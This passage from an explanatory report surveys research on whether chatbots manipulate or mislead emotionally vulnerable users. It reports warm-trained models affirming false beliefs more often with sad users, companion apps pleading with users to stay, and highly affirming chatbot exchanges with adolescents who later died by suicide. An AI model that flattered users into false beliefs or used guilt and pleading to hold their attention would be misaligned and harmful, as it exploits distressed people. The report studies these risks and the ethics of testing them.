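The warm models' disadvantage grew by about 4.5 points when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more likely to affirm false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. But most of this effect appears to come from the false belief itself, since the table shows that adding an emotion to a false belief raised the gap by only about one point.

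Warmth, rather than extra training in general, seems to be the cause. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to write coldly, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be. All five models date from 2024, so the gap may differ in current ones.

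No people took part in these tests, and the models weren't instructed to persuade anyone. The findings therefore support the claim that warm models treat sad users differently, but they don't show that sad users believe the answers. If sad users do believe them, a chatbot could harm these users by agreeing with them to console them, and a count of guilt or fear appeals wouldn't include this.

### Testing people who could be hurt

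The most direct experiment would assign people already in distress to receive either a guilt appeal or a neutral message. Researchers have good reason not to run it, since the guilt could make someone's condition worse. Such experiments also often require deception, because people may respond differently if they know a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. A person in crisis may be less able to cope with learning about the deception afterwards.

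Even a mild test can need many safeguards. Gressel and colleagues banned links and calls, monitored messages for signs of distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and set rules for stopping. At the end, they told participants the truth and offered to delete their data. They recorded no harm, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The screening that made the study acceptable also excluded the people most likely to be hurt, as did the health exclusions in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

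Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, each of which leaves part of the question open:

- **Simulated users** can't be hurt, and Williams and colleagues chose them partly for ethical reasons. They can reveal how a model treats someone who seems vulnerable, but how easily they give in depends on the model and instructions behind them. As the Gemini tests suggested, they can also make a model seem more manipulative than it is with real people.
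- **Low-stakes tasks**, such as installing a harmless app or judging an imaginary dilemma, allow real people to take part. People may agree to these more readily than they would hand over their savings, so Gressel and colleagues don't treat their 46% as a forecast of financial losses.
- **Case records** cover the people whom experiments leave out. They include scam victims' messages and the transcripts of adolescents who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, which Kim and colleagues describe as intimate and highly affirming. Such records can't show how often similar conversations end without harm, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

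A study could also remove a suspect tactic instead of adding one. A company whose companion app already pleads with people to stay could switch the pleas off for a random half of its consenting regular users, then compare mood, sleep and time on the app between the two halves. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and the sample would include lonely and distressed people who never join survey panels. An ethics committee would still have to decide whether the other half should go on receiving the pleas, and the company would have to agree to a test that might reduce the time people spend on its app.
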